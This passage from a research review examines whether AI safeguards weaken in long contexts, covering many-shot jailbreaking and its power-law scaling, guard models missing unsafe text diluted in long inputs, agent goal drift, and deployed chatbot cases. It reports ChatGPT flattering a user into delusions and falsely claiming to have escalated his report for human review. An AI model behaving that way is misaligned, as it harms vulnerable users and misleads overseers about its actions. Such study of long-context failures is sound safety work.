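The size of the drop in Grok's refusal rate is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the main text gives half the original rate, which would be about 40%.

Refusals clearly fell in only one of the four models, Grok, whereas a simple length limit would have lowered them in every model once the padding was long enough. Refusing less also didn't make Grok more capable of harmful tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so it was failing at tasks it no longer refused.

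In long contexts, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. If these two effects are independent, they multiply to $0.5\times(0.60/0.95)\approx0.32$, which roughly accounts for the drop. A safety test that reported only the harm score would make the model look much safer in long contexts, even though much of the change comes from lost ability.

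The researchers point out that the extra refusals may not come from safety training either. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tests of finding and reasoning about facts in long texts, where ChatGPT-5-mini tended to refuse to answer when the facts were deep in the text. In both cases, the model may be refusing because it has lost track of its task.

The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed most of the harmful work when the padding was fiction, less when it was Wikipedia articles on related subjects, still less with random tokens, and least with descriptions of other tasks. Its performance also declined more slowly when the padding came before the task description than after it. These contexts were equally long, so length alone can't explain the differences.

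The results are consistent with a looser version of the short-data account. If training doesn't determine how models behave at 100,000 tokens, refusals could become more or less common at that length, and the change could differ between models. The researchers suggest short training sequences as one possible reason for Grok's collapse. But the looser version would fit almost any result, so the experiment gives it little support.

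A small share of refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, and that share grew as contexts got longer, especially for Grok. This is worrying even where the refusal rate does not fall, because an agent that searches for a victim's details and then declines to write the threatening message has already done part of the harm.

The study covers only four models, all from 2025, and the companies that host them may have added their own safety filters. The padding is also a block of text rather than a conversation with earlier replies from the assistant, so the study tests the effect of length in tokens and leaves out most of what a long chat contains.

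### Long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models gave safe answers less often with the document than with the instruction alone. GPT-4o's rate of safe answers fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

The scoring exaggerates these drops. With a document, a model had to answer safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. With the instruction alone, it had to answer safely only once. If the two answers were independent and the document had no effect, GPT-4o's rate would fall from 73.7% to $0.737^2$, or 54%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's would fall from 89.9% to 81%, close to its measured 77.7%. The two answers are surely related, so the actual distortion is smaller, and it can't account for Llama's much larger drop.

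Two follow-up tests varied content and length separately. At a fixed length, all four models were least safe when the document was relevant to the instruction, and about equally safe with random words and irrelevant documents. As the context grew, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Those 500 words were the most relevant part of the document, so for the GPT models the subject seems to matter more than the length. The Llama results are some of the better evidence that length itself weakens refusals.

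Harmful material can also become harder to notice when harmless text surrounds it. *LongGuard* (2026) studied guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe and often screen an assistant's conversations. When harmless text lengthened the input, the share of unsafe samples the models caught fell from 76% at 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe text itself was repeated instead, the share fell by only about 18 points. Dilution therefore reduced detection more than length did, at least in these models. If assistants show a similar effect, they could miss one alarming remark a user makes in the middle of a long, ordinary conversation.

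Safety training on long inputs is another way to look for a length limit. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), whose separate project is also named *LongSafety*, built 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts. They trained models on each version alongside general long-context data. On a multiple-choice test of long-context safety, the short version raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.2 to 50.4, and the long version raised it to 54.5. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 51.4 to 59.1 with the short version and to 63.7 with the long one.

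The short examples produced a little over three fifths of the gain in both models, and the long contexts supplied the rest. This supports a limited form of the short-data account, in which safety training carries over to longer inputs but loses some of its effect. The benefit persisted when the researchers raised the test limit to 128,000 tokens, beyond the trained length of 32,000, although many test samples were probably too short to use the extra room.

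### A power law in the number of examples

Padding and documents contain no examples of how an assistant behaves. When a long context is instead filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, refusals can weaken, and this effect follows a regular statistical pattern.

The pattern concerns how unlikely a model finds an unwanted reply. Let $S(n)$ be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that reply, averaged over the reply's tokens, after $n$ examples. A high $S$ means the model is very unlikely to produce it. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that in many models $S$ falls as a power law,

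$$S(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha},\qquad \log S(n)=\log C-\alpha\log n .$$

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. $C$ sets the starting level, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the line falls. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies $S$ by the same factor, so the curve shows no particular length at which safety training stops working.

Fine-tuning can change the level, the slope or both, and it matters which. If a model starts to fail when $S$ drops to 1, setting $S(n)=1$ gives the number of examples at which it starts to fail, $n^*=C^{1/\alpha}$. The numbers below are invented.

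| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples until failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Higher starting level | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Flatter slope | 4 | 0.1 | about 1 million |
| No slope | 4 | 0 | never |

Doubling the level only moves the failure from 16 examples to 64, and a longer context window would soon fit that many. The flatter slope moves the failure beyond any current window, which prevents it in practice, though only a slope of zero would prevent it altogether. A developer who tested the second model with 16 examples would see complete success and could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

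Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the level but left the slope unchanged. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and ones in which the assistant behaved well despite a context full of bad behaviour. They attribute the difference to examples that prepared the model for inputs without the standard markers for user and assistant messages. Without those examples, the training didn't generalise beyond its own data.

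After fine-tuning, the slopes on three of the four test sets were slightly above zero (0.010, 0.002 and 0.001), so more examples no longer made the unwanted reply more likely. On the three sets of harmful questions, AI judges rated 54% to 79% of the original model's replies appropriate after the longest contexts, compared with at least 96% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before and didn't refuse more harmless requests, so the training had apparently taught it which examples to ignore.

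On the fourth test set the line still sloped downward, at −0.011, so failures were delayed rather than prevented. Ackerman and Panickssery project that they would begin at around 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token window they give for the model. But Huang, Liu and colleagues tested the same model with a limit of 128,000 tokens, so the projected failures may begin well within the context length it can handle.

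### Learning from context as updating a belief

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a theory of why training might change only the starting level. They treat the model as if it starts with prior odds on which of several behaviours the context calls for and revises those odds with every example.

In the simplest case there are two behaviours, an unwanted one and its alternative. If each example is $r$ times as likely under the unwanted behaviour, the odds in favour of that behaviour after $n$ examples are

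$$O_n=O_0\,r^{\,n}.$$

Suppose the prior odds $O_0$ are 1 to 1,000 and each example multiplies the odds by $r = 2$. The odds become even after about ten examples. If safety training cuts the prior odds to 1 in a million, the model needs about twenty examples, so making the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start only doubles the number needed. To prevent the change, training would have to bring $r$ down to 1, so that the model no longer treats the examples as evidence about how to behave.

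Real models seem to learn less from each further example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore write the logarithm of the odds as $b+\gamma N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the starting point and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The behaviour changes when this reaches zero, at

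$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, doubling the distance from $b$ to zero quadruples $N^*$, which only delays the unwanted behaviour. The model also predicts a sudden change, because the odds can shift for a long time before the behaviour becomes likely enough to notice. In tests on yes-or-no personality questions, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's actual probabilities.

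Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of that same Llama model. Tuning had lowered the prior odds of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples it became the more likely behaviour in both versions. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also changed the model's knowledge of the disfavoured behaviour. The theory is therefore compatible with the flatter slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery measured.

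On seven real language models, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as three rival formulas, including a power law. This doesn't establish that the models are Bayesian learners, and Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved it.

### Length or learning from context

These experiments suggest two possible explanations for failures in long contexts. Safety training may weaken as the context grows, whatever the context contains, or the model may be learning from its context, in which case length matters mainly because it leaves room for more examples.

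The most direct comparison comes from a study of agents with assigned goals, not refusals. For their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The agents had to pursue profit for a while, then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. Most models switched back less reliably the longer they had pursued profit.

Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift mostly disappeared, which is evidence against length as the cause. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions with meaningless strings, and drift rose with the number of such examples. They call this second result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

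Newer models resist goal drift better, but not completely. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had the other models take over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

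Good examples may help in the same way. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record begun by the steadier Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, although the differences were usually not statistically significant. If the same is true of refusals, an assistant that has behaved well through a long conversation should become steadier, and the dangerous conversations are those in which it has already complied with several harmful requests.

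Learning from examples can't explain all the results. Refusals changed in *When Refusals Fail* even though the random padding contained no conduct to imitate. The steady decline of the Llama 3.1 models in Lu, Cheng and colleagues' tests and the extra benefit of long safety examples also suggest that length has an effect. The power law and the experiments on goals, however, support learning from context.

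Even if learning from context is the main cause, short training data could also contribute, because it gives a model no practice at recovering from a run of bad replies. Ackerman and Panickssery gave a model that practice, and the slope flattened. However, their test contexts were no longer than their training ones, and their training mix also included long harmless conversations. Finding out whether the length or the bad examples made the difference would require training a second model on the harmless conversations alone.

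## What long conversations with deployed chatbots have shown

Some people have talked to deployed chatbots for far longer than most experiments run. Chatbots have failed seriously in some of these conversations, but nobody controlled their content, and companies rarely publish enough detail to separate the effect of length from other causes.

### Bing's limits on turns

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. About a week later, on 15 February according to Fortune (2023), Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in its intended tone.

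Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft said most users wouldn't encounter the tone problem because it took a lot of prompting. It didn't mention the length of training conversations. The confusion would be a case of using long contexts poorly, while the copying resembles Lu and colleagues' later finding that the user's latest message largely determines how assistant-like the reply is.

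Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, starting on 17 February according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. Users had to clear the context at the end of each session. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages (at least 25 turns).

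Microsoft soon raised the limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported an increase to 6 turns per session the following week, and its *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the later increase on 1 June. By then, users could hold sessions twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. Microsoft may have improved the model or the software around it, or decided that longer sessions were worth some strange replies. Its two posts don't give failure rates for any session length, so we can't infer much about the cause from the changes in the limit.

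### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented single case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent 21 days talking with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the total at more than a million words and 300 hours, or over 14 hours a day.

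Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the US National Security Agency. Brooks also came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

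When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the matter, and a few hours later it said that the session was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. The failure came at the end of a very long conversation, but length may have had little to do with it. A model without accurate information about its product's features might make the same claim in its first reply. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly.

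Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, who told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He then asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, and received general advice about checking ChatGPT's answers. If other users' reports got similar replies, OpenAI's count of such cases could have been too low.

Adler measured ChatGPT's behaviour with classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study users' emotional well-being. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025), Adler applied them to a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

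These percentages show how agreeable ChatGPT was, but not whether it became more agreeable as the conversation went on. If the sample was spread evenly over the three weeks, at least 70% of the messages in the first half must have shown unwavering agreement for the average to reach 85%, even if every message in the second half did. ChatGPT was therefore very agreeable well before the end. But the first half is half a million words long, so ChatGPT could still have become more agreeable early in the conversation. Testing the short-data account would require the same measurement for the first few turns and for ordinary conversations with the same model.

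There is some reason to think that the model was too agreeable in conversations of any length. Nolan cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who attributed part of the problem to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, put more weight on the conversation history. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports her as saying that chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course. The two explanations are compatible, since a sycophantic model would fill its own context with agreement and could then learn from it.

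The conversation's million words come to more than a million tokens, and GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000, so by the end ChatGPT could process at most about an eighth of the text at once. Once the window was full, the model's input stopped growing, so any further change in its behaviour must have come from the text's content, not its increasing length.

Brooks gave up his delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini may have helped because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him, or because it was a different model. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which Gemini and Grok encouraged the delusions of a simulated user who showed signs of psychosis, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. Gemini's lack of history with Brooks may therefore be part of why it responded better to him, although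 the test may have used a different version of Gemini.

Safeguards don't always weaken during a crisis. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder who told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his delusions and anger, but it later tried to calm him and urge him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day.

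### OpenAI's statements and tests

OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention wanting to end their life, but might give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

OpenAI's statement is important evidence that the problem exists, because the company can examine far more conversations than any outside researcher and had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI gave no figures and didn't say that short training conversations were responsible. Its example also fits every explanation considered so far. Between the first mention of suicide and the later reply, the context has grown, the model has written many more replies, and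 the user has probably said more about their situation.

Two months later, on 27 October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations, which it had based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. According to a chart caption, the October version of GPT-5 was safer when users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and its safety held up better over long conversations.

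The text of the announcement doesn't state how many conversations were in the set, how long they were or what counted as reliable. The definition matters because the 95% could refer to whole conversations or to single replies. If 95% of conversations contained no bad reply, one in twenty contained at least one. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have only a $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, chance of containing no bad reply.

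OpenAI also didn't explain which change to the model produced the improvement. It describes further post-training with guidance from clinicians but doesn't say whether the training conversations became longer. The October result would support the short-data account only if they did, and if a similar amount of extra training on short conversations would have helped less. In a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

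OpenAI's later tests reveal more about what happens during a conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card (a report on a model's safety tests), describes tests that use extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. A simulated user responds to what the model says and tries to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final reply of a conversation, but these score every reply, so they catch a model that gives dangerous advice at turn 10 and then recovers.

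The updated GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor in most of these tests but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI saw no such increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. One possible reason is that the simulated users were deliberately difficult. Another is that most real conversations are short, so a trial with ordinary users could easily miss a problem that appears only late in a conversation.

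The score in these tests is the percentage of all replies, early and late, that comply with OpenAI's policies. A model that complied for 45 turns and then failed on the next five would score 90%, the same as a model that failed once every ten turns. Only the first pattern would suggest that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. Publishing the score for each stage of the conversation would distinguish the two patterns.

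### Chat logs and production failures

Moore and colleagues had access to 4,761 conversations between chatbots and 19 people, all of whom reported psychological harm. The conversations averaged 82 messages, or about 41 turns, compared with fewer than five in ShareChat.

Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot that it was sentient were much more common in the longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards on these subjects may weaken over many turns, but also that such messages could be either a cause or a result of longer conversations. They report in their summary of the study that a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. If romance keeps people talking, long conversations will contain more of it even when the chatbot's behaviour at a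 given turn doesn't depend on how long the conversation has lasted.

The chatbots also responded to what users had just said. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most, although the user may have expressed romantic interest in response to many of the chatbot's earlier affectionate replies.

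Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These figures combine messages from all stages of a conversation, so they don't show whether the responses got worse as conversations went on. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and many of their participants came from a support group, so their sample can't be used to compare these conversations with equally long ones that did no harm.

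A study of ordinary chatbot use gives some idea of how many failures depend on earlier turns. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, reviewed failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring problems:

- forgetting a detail the user mentioned in passing
- failing to carry out an accumulated list of instructions
- using a value that the user has since changed
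- picking the wrong items from a list described over several turns
- acting before the user's conditions have been met
- misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to

They then checked how common these problems were in a separate sample of conversations that a rough filter had marked as likely to contain a problem. They randomly selected 2,000 with at least four user turns, removed duplicates and unusable records, and used a language model to help label the most severe failure in each of the remaining 1,875. Of these, 1,354 were labeled as having a substantial problem, and in 643 of those (47.5%) the main problem was one of the six.

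In this sample, nearly half of the conversations with a problem went wrong in a way that depended on several turns. The rest mostly involved invented facts, failed tools, lack of specialist knowledge, or safety and refusal problems. The sample can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot failed overall, because the filter was designed to find bad conversations. The share of problems that depended on several turns would also probably be lower if the sample had included conversations of one to three turns.

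The 47.5% also doesn't measure how many failures were caused by length, since a model can misunderstand "it" at turn four, well within the length of many training dialogues. Ye and colleagues put safety and refusal problems outside their six categories, so a refusal that weakened after a hundred turns would not count towards the figure. The result mostly concerns the kind of errors that sharded conversations produce, and provides little evidence about changes in character.

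Ye and colleagues also turned the six problems into a test with 209 artificial conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user complains about cat hair at turn 2 and asks for flower recommendations at turn 45, after dozens of turns about skincare, television and yoga. Recommending lilies would be dangerous because they are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations tested, but only 41.1% of its answers met every requirement.

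Some shorter conversations were harder than longer ones. No model scored above 64.8% on the tasks about waiting for a condition to be met, which lasted 12 to 15 turns. The best model scored 95.2% on the tasks about picking the right items, which lasted 22 to 55 turns. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task use different scoring rules and the researchers chose all the tasks partly for their difficulty. Still, it suggests that what a conversation requires can matter more than how long it is.

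### What these records leave out

Conversations that go badly are much more likely to become public than equally long ones that go well. Nolan mentions an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after lengthy chatbot conversations. In its October announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users that Santa Clara University mentions. Many of them would presumably have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, and the published cases can't show how often the chatbot helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

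Long conversations also offer more chances to fail. With an invented, independent risk of 0.1% per turn, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ turns is $1-0.999^n$, which gives these results:

| Turns | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

If each turn has the same independent 0.1% risk of failure, a hundred-turn conversation is about 19 times as likely to contain a failure as a five-turn one, even though the model's safety training has not weakened. If Bing had worked this way, Microsoft's five-turn limit would have made each session look much safer without protecting anyone who started another, because twenty sessions of five turns carry the same 9.5% risk as one session of a hundred. The limit could reduce failures per turn only if the earlier conversation affected the risk.

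A company could look for such an effect by counting the conversations that first fail at each turn. Among 10,000 conversations that all last 100 turns, a constant risk of 0.1% per turn would produce about 10 first failures at turn 1 and about 9 at turn 100, because slightly fewer conversations would still be free of failures. If 50 first failed at turn 100, the risk would have risen more than fivefold.

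Even that increase might not come from the model, because people in crisis may talk for longer. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of replies to people in crisis and 0.01% of replies to everyone else, at every turn. If people in crisis send 1% of the messages early in conversations but 20% of those after turn 100, the overall failure rate rises about tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.21%, even though the rate for each group stays the same.

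To rule this out, a company could use the method that Ding and colleagues applied to coding sessions. It would cut copies of each real conversation at turns 5, 50 and 200, then add the same message about suicide to every copy. Using the same conversations at all three lengths would ensure that the people who talk longest are also represented at turn 5.

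## Training on longer dialogues and what it changes

If the short-data account is right, adding longer dialogues to a model's training should remove the problem, and adding the same amount of data in short dialogues should not. Several teams have improved their models by training them on multi-turn dialogues. But Graf and colleagues also tried adding the same amount of data in short dialogues, and this produced most of the same gain.

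### Ten thousand extra dialogues

Graf and colleagues first built a test in which the final request stays the same and only the conversation before it changes. They took single-turn requests from AlpacaEval, an existing test, and placed each at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns. The earlier turns are on the same subject, but the final request makes sense without them. For example, a user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks for a description of the last seconds of a championship in a commentator's voice. GPT-4 supplied the earlier replies, so every model continues from the same history.

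Each model answers the final request twice, once after the conversation and once with no history, and GPT-4.1 picks the better answer. The self-comparison score is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4.1 picks the answer given after the conversation. A score of 50 means the conversation made no difference, and a lower score means it made the answers worse. A second score compares the answer given after the conversation with GPT-4's answer to the request alone.

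Nine of the ten models scored below 50 on the self-comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 and GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 40.2, although its win rate against GPT-4 was only 18.7%, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5 Chat. In all three open families (Olmo, Qwen and Llama), the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. Style could explain some of the deficit, because the self-comparison doesn't correct for answer length and a model might copy the manner of GPT-4's earlier replies.

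Graf and colleagues built their training dialogues from real user prompts in Olmo 3's training data. They put related questions or paraphrases before each prompt, as Olmo 3's developers had done for some of their preference data, which gave dialogues of two to eight user turns. Language models wrote the added questions and the replies. Some training runs also included "self-talk", in which a model plays a user who changes an instruction, asks for clarification or follows up on something new.

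The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU, which tests knowledge, are both single-turn.

| Training | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT plus 10,000 stacked dialogues | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT plus 20,000 stacked and self-talk dialogues | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
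| Preference training, single-turn only | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference training plus 10,000 stacked dialogues | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Preference training plus 20,000 stacked and self-talk dialogues | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

In SFT, 10,000 dialogues raised the self-comparison score by almost 13 points but lowered both single-turn scores by about five. In preference training, the same number of dialogues raised the self-comparison score by about six points and barely lowered the single-turn scores. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT is more sensitive to the quality of the model that wrote the replies. The proportion of new data may also matter, since preference training added the dialogues to a far larger set of existing pairs, while the SFT runs continued from a finished model with the new data.

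### The same dialogues cut short

To test whether the improvement came from the extra turns or simply from more chat data, Graf and colleagues cut the 10,000 stacked and self-talk dialogues to at most one, two or four user turns and repeated the training.

| Longest added dialogue | SFT, self-comparison | SFT, win rate against GPT-4 | Preference training, self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30.1 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
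| 1 turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 38.9 |
| 2 turns | 43.5 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| 4 turns | 41.8 | 21.3 | 42.9 |
| 8 turns | 41.9 | 20.7 | 40.9 |

In SFT, the single-turn version produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points (86%) that the full dialogues gained on the self-comparison, and about two thirds of the gain on the other two measures. Graf and colleagues correctly conclude that extra chat data can't account for the whole improvement, but it does account for most of it. The losses on IFEval and MMLU also appeared with single-turn data, so the extra turns didn't cause them.

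Training on a second turn helped a little more, and training on turns three to eight added almost nothing. A model trained on extra dialogues of at most two turns did about as well on test conversations of up to eight turns as a model trained on extra dialogues of up to eight. If models faltered once conversations exceeded the length they were trained on, the first model should have done worse. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but there is no sign of steady improvement with longer training dialogues.

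The win rate against GPT-4 fell as test conversations got longer, but models trained on the extra multi-turn dialogues did better at every length and declined less. The test is fairly easy, though, because the conversations stay on one subject, the last request can be answered without the earlier turns, and nobody argues or becomes upset. The test also measures answer quality over eight turns, which is very different from character or refusals over a hundred.

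### A model as its own teacher

The sharded test is harder because the model has to combine facts from several messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) note in *Found in Conversation* that a model that fails a sharded problem can often solve it when all the facts arrive in one message. They therefore use the model's own single-message answers to train its behaviour in conversation.

The training conversations use school arithmetic problems that don't appear in the test, each split into three to eight pieces. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies in which the assistant waits or asks for more information while facts are missing. Early replies are general because the conversation doesn't yet show what is missing. Later ones may request a specific detail if a judge confirms that it is both missing and necessary. The final reply is a correct answer that the same model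 produced when given all the pieces in one list.

After SFT, the second stage works as follows:

1. The model being trained, called the student, goes through the sharded conversation and writes its own reply to each message except the last.
2. The original model, called the teacher, receives all the pieces in one list and writes an answer.
3. Both models process the teacher's answer one token at a time, the student with the conversation before it and the teacher with the list. At each position, each model gives a probability to every possible next token.
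4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

Let $p_t$ be the teacher's probabilities at position $t$ of the answer, $q_t$ the student's, and $m_t$ the average of the two. The distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{Y}}\left[\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,m_t)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,m_t)\right],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)},$$

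where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of positions in the answer. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the snowball problem, suppose the teacher gives "five" hours a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1, while the student, still attached to its early guess, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss at that token is about 0.21. If the student's probabilities move to 0.8 and 0.2, it drops to 0.01.

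The second stage teaches the student to reach the right answer after whatever it has already said. It doesn't directly train the student's earlier replies, even though they affect the final answer.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 44.7% of the sharded problems before training. SFT raised this to 55.6%. Distillation with scripted waiting replies in the history raised it to 60.0%, and distillation with the student's own replies raised it to 71.7%. The original model solved 71.5% when it received the pieces in one list, so the last method closed the whole gap. The trained model's score may be slightly inflated, since a sharded conversation allows another attempt after a wrong early answer.

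All three trained versions used conversations of three to eight pieces, so about three fifths of the total gain (16 of 27 points) came from changing the training signal, not the length of the data. The largest single gain came from letting the student practise after its own replies, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of distribution shift. Better arithmetic doesn't explain the improvement, because the model's score on the listed form barely moved, from 71.5% to 72.3%.

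The method worked on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. However, it lowered the accuracy of the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, on the listed form from 60.2% to 52.6%. Simpler remedies did badly. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec instructed Llama 3.1 8B to wait for all the facts, its accuracy fell to 31.3%. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama to teach the 3-billion one in the usual way also made the smaller model worse, perhaps because the teacher also loses accuracy in conversations.

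The skill carried over to other tasks with little extra training. After SFT on at most 67 conversations about calling software tools, Llama 3.1 8B's score on that task rose from 45.0% to 84.9%. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the required answer format. Chen, Wu and Leskovec give that explanation for two other models that beat their own original single-message scores. In a small trial with 20 arithmetic problems, the trained model solved 69.5% when the simulated user gave false values and later corrected them, compared with 71.0% when the user was reliable.

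These results suggest that the original training lacked practice with incomplete requests. Such practice needs more than one turn, but the conversations averaged only about five turns. That is roughly the length of the dialogues that Meta and Anthropic were already using for preference training.

### Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, a model can practise entire conversations and learn from how they turn out, but it is hard to decide which replies deserve the credit. In the simplest version, a program scores the end of the conversation and every reply gets that score. If 39 replies were good and the 40th ruined the result, training discourages all 40.

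Success also becomes rarer as conversations get longer. A common method called GRPO generates a group of attempts at the same task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. Suppose that each reply is good enough with independent probability $p$ and that a conversation of $n$ turns succeeds only if all its replies are. The chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

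$$1-(1-p^{\,n})^{G}-p^{\,nG}.$$

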